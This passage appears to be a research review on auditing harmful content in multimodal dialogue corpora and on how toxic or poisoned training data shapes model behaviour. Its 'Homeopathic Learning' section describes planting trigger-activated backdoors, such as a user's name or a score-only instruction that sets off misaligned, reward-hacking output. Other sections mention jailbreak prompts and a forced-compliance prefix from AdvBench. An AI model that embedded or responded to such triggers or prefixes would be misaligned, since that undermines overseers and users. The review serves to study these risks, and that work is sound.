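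Gemini's safety system blocked 1.2% of the frame-based inputs. Among videos found by searching for harmful keywords, it blocked those from nudity searches most often, at 4.8%. The blocked items hardly affect a total near 30%, but if only 0.5% of a corpus is explicit, the blocked items could include most of the explicit dialogues.

Saffari and Pierri treat the annotators' kappa of 0.54 as a ceiling for the model, but a model could score higher, because labels two people settle together should be more reliable than either person's first answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a cheap model from 2025, so its score doesn't show what the best models of late 2026 can do.

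Models have done better in other tests. On De Grazia and colleagues' videos, about half of which were sexist, GPT-4o was right 83.5% of the time with text and frames (a kappa of about 0.67) and 79.5% with text alone. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues report model accuracy within about 3% of human reviewers' at less than a tenth of the cost. Specialists review the model's instructions for each policy, and the team tunes those instructions to reduce false positives. The team compares a model's measurements with majority votes from three people before using them, and still sends a random subsample to human reviewers every day.

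### When disagreement is not an error

A single correct label can hide real differences of opinion, which researchers call human label variation. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer, 2025) tested whether models reproduce the spread of human answers. It used 300 posts that TikTok had removed, all about a German state election. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement related to kappa, was 0.81 for whether a post was political but only 0.48 for whether it was intolerant.

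Ruiz and colleagues ran each model five times on the disputed questions. They compared the share of runs that answered yes with the share of people who did, then averaged the squared differences, so lower scores are better. On intolerance, Google's Gemma models scored 0.37, 0.17 and 0.31, from smallest to largest, and Alibaba's Qwen models scored 0.23, 0.12 and 0.20. The middle-sized model came closest to the human answers in both families. But the middle-sized Qwen model also missed 28% of the political posts, more than any other model, so a general tendency to answer no may explain part of its good score.

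A model can match the majority every time and still overstate the average of human answers, for example by answering yes in all five runs when only three of five people do. Auditors should therefore compare a model with people using the same rule for combining answers, such as averaging or majority vote, that they use to calculate the published share.

### Correcting a model with a human sample

Treating a model's labels as if people had made them can bias both estimates and margins of error, as *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) explains. Prediction-powered inference corrects this. A model labels the whole corpus and people label a random sample of it, so the error rates don't have to carry over from another dataset. The estimator in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) can be rearranged as

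$$\hat\pi=\bar h+\lambda\,(F_{\text{rest}}-F_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $\bar h$ is the share of the sample that people mark as harmful, and the two values of $F$ are the model's flag rates in the rest of the corpus and in the sample. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the model influences the estimate. Suppose people mark 0.5% of the sample, and the model flags 1.5% of the sample but only 1.4% of the rest, so the sample probably has a slightly higher share of harmful dialogues than the corpus as a whole. With a weight of 0.3, the formula lowers the estimate to 0.47%.

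The estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the model is biased, but a poorly chosen weight makes it less precise. For a model with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, the best weight at 0.5% prevalence is about 0.3. A weight of 1 would more than double the variance compared with using the human labels alone.

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) lists disease prevalence and toxicity ratings among the method's uses. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the method reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction of roughly $R^2$, the squared correlation between the model's labels and people's. For Gemini on the TikTok videos, $R^2$ is 0.18, so using its labels would save about 18% of the human labels. The model in the rare-category example would save 23%, or 64% if its false-positive rate fell to 0.1%.

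*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) presents a method whose intervals stay valid no matter when the auditors stop labelling. In a test on news headlines, it combined three inexpensive models with 616 human labels to produce an interval 10 percentage points wide, while the best competing method needed 742 human labels for the same width. But 55% of those headlines were misinformation, and an interval that wide would be useless for a prevalence near 0.5%.

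For rare categories, auditors gain more by sampling flagged dialogues more heavily, as Dobi and colleagues do with high-scoring items. In the same example, the prediction-powered correction makes 5,000 random labels about as informative as 6,500 uncorrected ones. Labelling 500 flagged and 4,500 unflagged dialogues is as informative as about 16,700 random labels. However, each annotator who rates the full sample would see about 150 harmful dialogues instead of 25, so the auditors should divide the flagged dialogues among more people.

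### A protocol for an audit

The following procedure combines these methods for a large multimodal dialogue corpus.

1. Write definitions of the categories, with borderline examples and rules for quotations, reclaimed slurs and accounts of abuse. Choose the main rule for combining answers before anyone sees the results.
2. Save a fixed version of the corpus and, where the law allows, the items that its filters removed. Compare the images with hash lists of known child sexual abuse material before showing any to annotators, and report matches to the responsible child-protection organisation.
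3. Have a vision-language model score each dialogue together with its pictures. Record the model version and instructions, and keep its probabilities as well as its yes-or-no answers, because *Beyond Hard Labels* finds that they can make corrected estimates more precise. Put dialogues that the model refuses to score in a separate group.
4. Run a pilot in which three annotators independently label a few hundred dialogues. Rewrite instructions that cause avoidable disagreement, and use the results to plan the main sample.
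5. Draw random samples from the high-scoring, low-scoring and refused groups, and record each dialogue's chance of selection. Label many low-scoring dialogues as well, because favouring high scores too strongly can backfire. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, a moderate preference narrowed the interval by about 46%, but the most extreme setting made it 2.9 times as wide as the moderate one.
6. Recruit and train annotators with different backgrounds, and pay them for breaks and meetings as well as labelling. Have three people rate each dialogue with all its pictures before they discuss it, and ask whether the harm comes from the text, the images or both. Limit daily exposure and pass skipped dialogues to someone else.
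7. Ask an expert to settle disagreements if the audit needs a final label for each dialogue, but keep the original answers.
8. Calculate the prevalence of each category, weighting each dialogue by the inverse of its chance of selection. Base the margins of error on dialogues rather than individual judgments, and show how the result changes under other combining rules.
9. Publish the sample sizes, the number of marks each dialogue received, kappa for each category, and the numbers of skipped and refused dialogues, along with the instructions to annotators and models. If the corpus or the model changes, have people label a new random sample before reusing the correction.

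## How harmful training data changes what models say, 2021 to 2026

Developers need to know how common harmful content is in a corpus and how it affects what a model trained on that corpus will say. In 2017 Henderson and colleagues found that two small dialogue models, using random sampling, gave offensive replies about as often as such replies appeared in their Twitter training data. Later experiments found a less direct relationship. In one, removing a few hundred of several hundred thousand training examples made a model refuse more harmful requests. In another, training on text from a notoriously abusive forum made a model easier to correct.

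### Replies that agree with an insult

A reply can be harmful without containing anything offensive. If someone posts a slur about immigrants and a chatbot answers "I know, right?", a classifier that checks only the reply won't flag it. In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) measured how often people and models agree with offensive comments. They had DialoGPT, which was trained on 147 million Reddit threads, and OpenAI's GPT-3 each add a reply to 2,000 Reddit conversations. Five crowdworkers then judged whether each comment was offensive and whether it agreed with earlier comments. A label required at least two of the five votes. The dataset, ToxiChat, overrepresents offensive threads, so its rates don't estimate prevalence on Reddit.

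People agreed in 42% of replies to offensive comments but in only 13% of replies to safe ones. Baheti and colleagues suspect that users who dislike an offensive comment mostly don't answer it, so most replies come from users who approve. Both models were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one. Counting the offensive comments in the training data would not have predicted this, because the pattern depends on which users reply to which comments.

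DialoGPT's training data excluded threads with offensive phrases. The crowdworkers still marked 179 of its 2,000 replies as offensive, although only about six of those contained profanity. They marked 389 of GPT-3's replies as offensive, and about 40% of those contained profanity. The phrase filter seems to have reduced profanity in DialoGPT's replies more than it reduced other offensive content. MMDialog also excludes dialogues with explicit offensive words, so a model trained on it might likewise produce insults that contain little profanity.

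Baheti and colleagues then trained DialoGPT further on replies that their classifiers had rated safe, or both safe and neutral towards the previous comment. They tested the models on 500 threads that ended with an offensive comment, and scored the replies with the same classifiers. They also tested Blender, a Facebook chatbot whose training ended with 5,000 polite conversations between crowdworkers.

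| Model | Offensive replies | Replies that agree |
|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 29.6% | 13.8% |
| DialoGPT, further trained on safe replies | 16.0% | 18.4% |
| DialoGPT, further trained on safe and neutral replies | 18.2% | 9.0% |
| Blender | 19.6% | 24.2% |

Safe replies nearly halved the rate of offensive language but seem to have increased agreement, though with 500 threads the increase is only just significant (p ≈ 0.05). People in friendly conversations often agree with each other, and a model that learns this pattern may also agree with a racist remark. Requiring replies to be neutral as well as safe reduced both problems.

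Two annotators checked replies to 250 of the threads. They found that training on safe and neutral replies reduced offensive replies from 26.0% to 18.4% and agreement from 21.2% to 17.2%, though the drop in agreement could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.26). Blender was the least offensive model, unlike in the automatic scoring, and again agreed most often. It was the only one of the four models that used beam search, which favours commonplace replies and may partly explain both results.

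### Adding toxic examples

In *ToViLaG*, Wang, Yi and colleagues (2023) tested how known proportions of toxic data affect models that caption pictures or generate pictures from captions. They fine-tuned (further trained) each model on 100,000 image-text pairs. Between 1% and 10% were toxic, with pornographic, bloody or violent pictures, obscene or abusive text, or both. The rest came from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs.

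They measured the effect with a metric of their own, WInToRe. Classifiers give every input and output a toxicity score between 0 and 1. At each of several thresholds, the metric subtracts the share of outputs above the threshold from the share of inputs above it, and it then averages these differences:

$$\text{WInToRe}=\frac{(X_1-Y_1)+(X_2-Y_2)+\dots+(X_M-Y_M)}{M}$$

Here $X_m$ is the share of inputs that score above the $m$-th of $M$ thresholds, and $Y_m$ is the share of outputs that do. Suppose that 80% of prompts and 10% of pictures score above 0.3, and that 60% of prompts and 4% of pictures score above 0.6. The differences are 70 and 56 points, so WInToRe is their average, 63%. A higher value means less toxic output.

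An older metric measures the share of inputs for which at least one of several outputs is toxic. If each output has a 2% chance of being toxic, that metric gives 18% with ten outputs per input and 87% with a hundred, for the same model. WInToRe avoids this problem, but its value depends on how toxic the inputs are, so its scores are comparable only if they come from the same inputs.

The score of the image generator Stable Diffusion fell from 80.1 to 77.9 after fine-tuning on pairs of which 5% had both toxic text and a toxic picture. If the test prompts stayed the same, the share of toxic pictures rose by 2.2 percentage points, averaged over the thresholds. Before any such fine-tuning, six image generators scored between 79.3 and 81.4 on toxic prompts, a range of about two points. Because the starting value of 80.1 matches the score of the original Stable Diffusion, the comparison doesn't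 separate the effect of the toxic pairs from that of fine-tuning on 95,000 COCO pairs.

Pairs that were toxic in both text and image did more damage than pairs in which only the model's target output was toxic. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a more explicit link between the text and the image. If a pornographic picture has the caption "a woman on a sofa", the model also learns the caption's innocent meaning, because COCO has many harmless pictures with similar captions. If the caption is obscene, there are hardly any harmless pairs from which the model could learn another meaning.

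The test may exaggerate this difference for image generators because its prompts were toxic captions, which resemble the text in the doubly toxic pairs. Explicit pictures with innocent captions might do more of their damage on ordinary prompts. Whether the harm is in the text, the picture or both still matters for training, and the audit of YTD-18M and MMDialog doesn't record it.

The same amount of added toxic data also affected models differently. Stable Diffusion and the captioning model GIT had the most toxic output of the models tested this way, but their toxicity increased relatively little with more toxic pairs. The image generator LAFITE and the captioning models GRIT and CLIP-ViL were more sensitive. Even without added toxic data, captioning models varied widely when shown about 21,600 toxic pictures. With ten captions per picture, OFA wrote at least one toxic caption for 3.4% of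 the pictures, and a version of BLIP2 did so for 40.4%. OFA's training data were smaller and cleaner, but the two models also differ in design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the data. Larger versions of the same model tended to be more toxic.

### When clean data makes poisoned data stronger

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding harmless data can strengthen the effect of harmful data instead of diluting it. They told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. They then trained a fresh copy of the same model on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the copy gave German answers to 72% of questions that mentioned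 Michael and to none that didn't.

This experiment relies on subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait to a copy of itself through apparently unrelated data. Other experiments in the paper don't. In one, the harmful examples were answers that cheated to get a good score, each paired with an instruction that only the score mattered. After training on these alone, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time, about the same as before. After training on a mix of 20% cheating answers and 80% ordinary ones, the rate rose to 15.7% when the instruction was present, but did not rise with an ordinary instruction.

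Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression. In simplified form, the strength of the unwanted behaviour is

$$\text{behaviour}=a\cdot\text{task}+b\cdot\text{trigger}$$

where task and trigger are 1 if present and 0 if absent. The trigger is the name Michael or the instruction about the score. All the poisoned examples contain both, so they determine only the sum $a+b$, and training tends to put most of the weight on the task. The behaviour then doesn't appear in other conversations. Clean examples contain the task without the trigger or the behaviour, which pushes $a$ towards zero. The trigger now has to account for the behaviour, and it can set it off in conversations about anything.

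Scraped dialogues could contain such a contrast by accident. Suppose most of the racist replies in a corpus follow posts with a particular emoji, while similar posts without it get friendly replies. A model might learn to be racist mainly after that emoji, and a test using prompts without it would miss the problem. Clarke and colleagues created their triggers deliberately, so their experiments don't show how often this happens with scraped data.

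The results are evidence against testing a suspicious part of a corpus by training a small model on that part alone. In training sets of 30,000 number lists, the share of German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and fell to zero when all of them were. The results also suggest that an imperfect filter can help. In another experiment, obsolete bird names led a model to answer like someone from the 19th century. It did so in 77.3% of answers that followed the trigger when the training set had 600 obsolete names and 20,000 modern ones, but in only 7.7% when a set of the same size had 100 obsolete names.

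### Removing flagged examples

The vision-language model LLaVA-1.5 is built on Vicuna, a language model that refuses many harmful requests. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, found that learning to talk about pictures made the language model refuse fewer such requests. They ran Llama-Guard, a classifier for unsafe conversations, over LLaVA's fine-tuning data, and it flagged 247 examples, including explicit sexual material, insults about religions, and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). The 2,000 safety images they later added made up 0.3% of the data, which implies a total of about 670,000 examples and a flag rate of roughly 0.04%, or one in 2,700.

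The team retrained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA without the flagged examples. For each size, they either updated all the weights or used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. The table shows how many of the 200 unsafe prompts in the XSTest benchmark each model complied with. The team counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as compliance, so a confused answer could count too.

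| Model | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, the original language model | 19 (9.5%) | 11 (5.5%) |
| LLaVA, all weights | 53 (26.5%) | 20 (10.0%) |
| LLaVA, all weights, without flagged examples | 45 (22.5%) | 13 (6.5%) |
| LLaVA, LoRA | 62 (31.0%) | 29 (14.5%) |
| LLaVA, LoRA, without flagged examples | 43 (21.5%) | 21 (10.5%) |

A test with 200 prompts can't measure small improvements well. The drop from 53 to 45 could easily be chance (p is about 0.35), and so could each drop for the larger model (p is about 0.2). The drop from 62 to 43 is more convincing (p is about 0.03).

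These calculations treat the answers as separate samples, although every model received the same prompts. A paired test would count only the prompts on which the outcome changed. The drop from 53 to 45 could come from eight prompts switching from compliance to refusal and none switching back, which would give a p-value of 0.008. It could also come from 20 prompts switching to refusal and 12 to compliance, which would give a p-value of about 0.2.

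AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful instructions, provides stronger evidence. In one version of the test, the researchers told the model to begin its answer with "Absolutely, here's". When the larger LoRA model was trained without the flagged examples, its compliance in this version fell from 82.7% to 63.3%, far more than sampling error would explain. Compliance also fell in the other seven AdvBench comparisons. Randomness in training may explain part of each difference, and repeated runs would show how much, but it is unlikely to have lowered compliance in all eight comparisons.

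Removing the flagged examples didn't restore Vicuna's behaviour. The cleaned 7-billion-parameter models complied with 45 and 43 of the unsafe XSTest prompts, compared with Vicuna's 19, and both gaps are well beyond chance. Llama-Guard probably missed some harmful examples. But harmless training data may also weaken refusals, as Zong and colleagues point out, and a filter for harmful content can't prevent that. XSTest also includes safe prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to shoot a photo. Vicuna answered 74% of these and LLaVA 91%, so LLaVA had become less likely to refuse in general.

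The LoRA models had the larger losses before cleaning, but not consistently afterwards. Zong and colleagues suggest that LoRA learns more readily from a few examples, including bad ones. If so, the effect of the same 0.04% of harmful data can depend on how a developer trains the model.

### Filtering before pretraining

Filtering the data used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, has side effects. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) tested filters on two large text collections and reports that a model trained without toxic text produced less of it but was also worse at recognising it. Filtering for quality, which removes badly written pages, made the model worse at recognising toxic text and more likely to produce it.

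*Safe-CLIP* (Poppi, Poppi and colleagues, 2023) compared two image encoders, OpenAI's CLIP and a version trained on DataComp, whose filters had removed about a fifth of the original pairs. The paper used explicit or otherwise harmful sentences to search a pool of 1,000 harmful pictures and 10,000 pictures from LAION-400M. When the harmful pictures were pornographic ones from the NudeNet collection, the top result was harmful in 57.1% of searches with the original CLIP and 55.6% with the DataComp version. When they covered themes such as violence and discrimination, the rates were 47.8% and 64.0%.

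That rise may reflect a better encoder rather than more harmful associations learned from the filtered data. The DataComp version was also better at matching harmless sentences with harmless pictures, and a better encoder should match a violent sentence with the violent picture it describes. The two encoders were also trained on different collections. A fair test of the filter would train one encoder on pairs from a collection before filtering and another on an equal number of the pairs that remain afterward.

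### Toxic data and easier correction

Few people use a model straight after pretraining. Developers usually train it further to be helpful and to avoid abuse, so its behavior after that training matters most. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) found that further pretraining made a model less likely to produce toxic text unprompted, but that prompts could still elicit toxic text.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked whether toxic pretraining data could make this correction work better. They trained language models with about a billion parameters on C4, a filtered web collection, and added increasing amounts of text from the forum 4chan, up to 25% of the total. They kept the amount of C4 text constant so that a reduction in clean data could not explain any harm. They trained two models on each mixture, using different random seeds.

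Their main correction method is steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it writes. The researchers first train simple classifiers to tell toxic from harmless text using the activations in each part of the model. They then pick the 30 attention heads (small components that combine information from earlier words) whose activations separate the two best, and shift those activations away from toxicity. A larger shift removes more toxicity but interferes more with ordinary writing. The last column of the table measures this interference as the model's loss, or prediction error, on ordinary web text. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is better in every column.

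| Pretraining data and steering | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan, none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean, weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan, weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean, strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |

Without steering, the model trained with 4chan data was clearly more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model on both ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, at almost the same loss. The advantage was less clear with stronger steering. At a loss of about 2.85 to 2.88, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts.

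Li and colleagues think that a model needs enough toxic examples to represent toxicity separately from other concepts. They define the entanglement of a concept $i$ as

$$E_i=\max_{j\neq i}\,|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

where $v_i$ is the direction in the model's activations that represents the concept, scaled to length 1. If the direction for "toxic" nearly coincides with the one for "informal", pushing the model away from toxicity also pushes it away from slang. In a toy model that had to fit twelve patterns into four dimensions, rare patterns were more entangled than common ones, and adding examples of them reduced the difference. In the larger models, the classifiers could also detect toxicity more accurately after training with 4chan data.

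The benefit of the 4chan data depended on the correction method. After direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts was 29.7 for the clean model and 13.0 for the model with 10% 4chan data. After ordinary fine-tuning on good answers, the scores were 28.0 and 25.8 respectively. With strong steering, an attack designed to force harmful answers succeeded on 46% of 200 prompts against the clean model and 38.5% against the 4chan model, a gap that could be chance (p is about 0.13).

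The result for 10% also looks somewhat better than it should, because Li and colleagues chose that share for its performance on ToxiGen, one of the two benchmarks in their comparison. They expect the best share to vary and advise developers to find it by experiment. The models were small and processed only text. If a developer releases a model's weights, users can turn off the steering and use the more toxic underlying model. The argument also doesn't apply to child sexual abuse material or intimate photographs published without consent, which harm the people in them regardless of what a model later generates.

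### Correcting vision-language models

Adding good examples to LLaVA's training data worked better than removing bad ones. Zong and colleagues built VLGuard, about 3,000 instructions with answers, covering 2,000 pictures. The answers refuse harmful requests or explain what is wrong with a picture. When they mixed VLGuard into LLaVA's training data, the 7-billion-parameter model's compliance with unsafe XSTest prompts fell from 26.5% to 4.0%, below Vicuna's 9.5%. Its compliance with harmful instructions presented as pictures of text fell from 90% to zero.

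Safety fine-tuning can easily make a model refuse safe requests. After fine-tuning on VLGuard alone, LLaVA answered only 42% of the safe XSTest prompts. Adding 5,000 ordinary examples raised this to 81%, still below the 91% it answered before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on a text-only safety set was not enough to make the model refuse harmful pictures. It still failed to refuse 57% of those in VLGuard, compared with 73% before fine-tuning and 0.2% after training on VLGuard. VLGuard's test pictures come from the same sources as its training pictures, so the 0.2% figure probably overstates how well the training would work on pictures from other sources.

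Another approach corrects the encoder that turns pictures or text into numbers and leaves the rest of the system unchanged. *Safe-CLIP* fine-tunes CLIP on matched harmless and harmful examples. The corrected encoder learns to give a harmful picture roughly the same numbers that the original encoder gave its harmless match. For example, it would represent a bloody street fight much like two men talking in the street. Harmless pictures keep about the same numbers as before, so existing systems can use the new encoder without retraining. In the NudeNet search, the corrected encoder cut harmful top results from 57.1% to 8.4%, while the encoder trained on filtered data had barely improved on the original.

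Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldCLIP*, refined the method by labelling the safety of text and pictures separately. Programs had generated the training pairs that were meant to be harmful, but in nearly half of them the text, the picture or both were harmless. *Safe-CLIP* had treated both sides of every generated pair as harmful, whereas *ShieldCLIP* redirects only the harmful side. On a set of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, the new method reduced Stable Diffusion's rate of harmful output from 38.1% to 3.5%. When the team instead treated everything generated as harmful, the rate was 6.7%.

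The classifiers that measured these rates had also labelled the training pictures, which could have biased the comparison. Poppi and colleagues therefore repeated it with LlavaGuard, which had not been used for the labelling. The rate fell from 24.8% to 1.8%, so the improvement doesn't depend on one set of classifiers.

They also put the corrected encoder into a version of LLaVA and asked it to describe 1,000 pornographic pictures from NudeNet. The share of harmful captions fell from 58.6% to 12.5%. Some of the new captions were harmless because they were wrong. The model described a sink full of what looked like blood as a sink filled with water and a floating spoon, and it described a sex toy as a hot dog. These mistakes may be acceptable in a children's app, but they would mislead a blind user or a content moderator.

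Stronger correction also made generated pictures less realistic. For harmful prompts from the team's own dataset, 3.3% of Stable Diffusion's pictures were harmful with settings that favoured preserving the original encoder, 1.0% with the chosen settings, and 0.7% with the most aggressive ones. Across the same three settings, the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, rose from 15.1 to 17.8 to 19.6.

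Correcting a dialogue model's image encoder would do little about insults the model has learned from text. Crowdworkers labelled content in MMDialog as hate speech more often than as sexual content, so developers of a model trained on it would also have to correct the part that writes replies.

### A missing test for YTD-18M

Han and colleagues filtered YTD-18M so that CHAMPAGNE would not learn harmful language, but they did not test its replies for harm. Their automatic tests on conversation benchmarks measured perplexity and how varied the model's three-word sequences were. Insults can raise the variety score as much as harmless replies can. Perplexity on mostly polite conversations also gives little idea of how the model would answer a racist remark.

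A direct test would train two copies of the smallest CHAMPAGNE model (241 million parameters), one on the filtered corpus and the other on a mix of the same size that includes the segments the safety filter removed. Both would reply to the same conversations, some ending with an insult or an explicit picture. Annotators would then judge whether each reply is offensive and whether it agrees with something offensive.

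If one model gave harmful replies 2% of the time and the other 1%, the researchers would need about 2,300 replies from each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They should train each version several times, because the random seed can also change a model's behaviour. Repeating the test after giving both versions the same safety training would show whether the filter still makes a difference.
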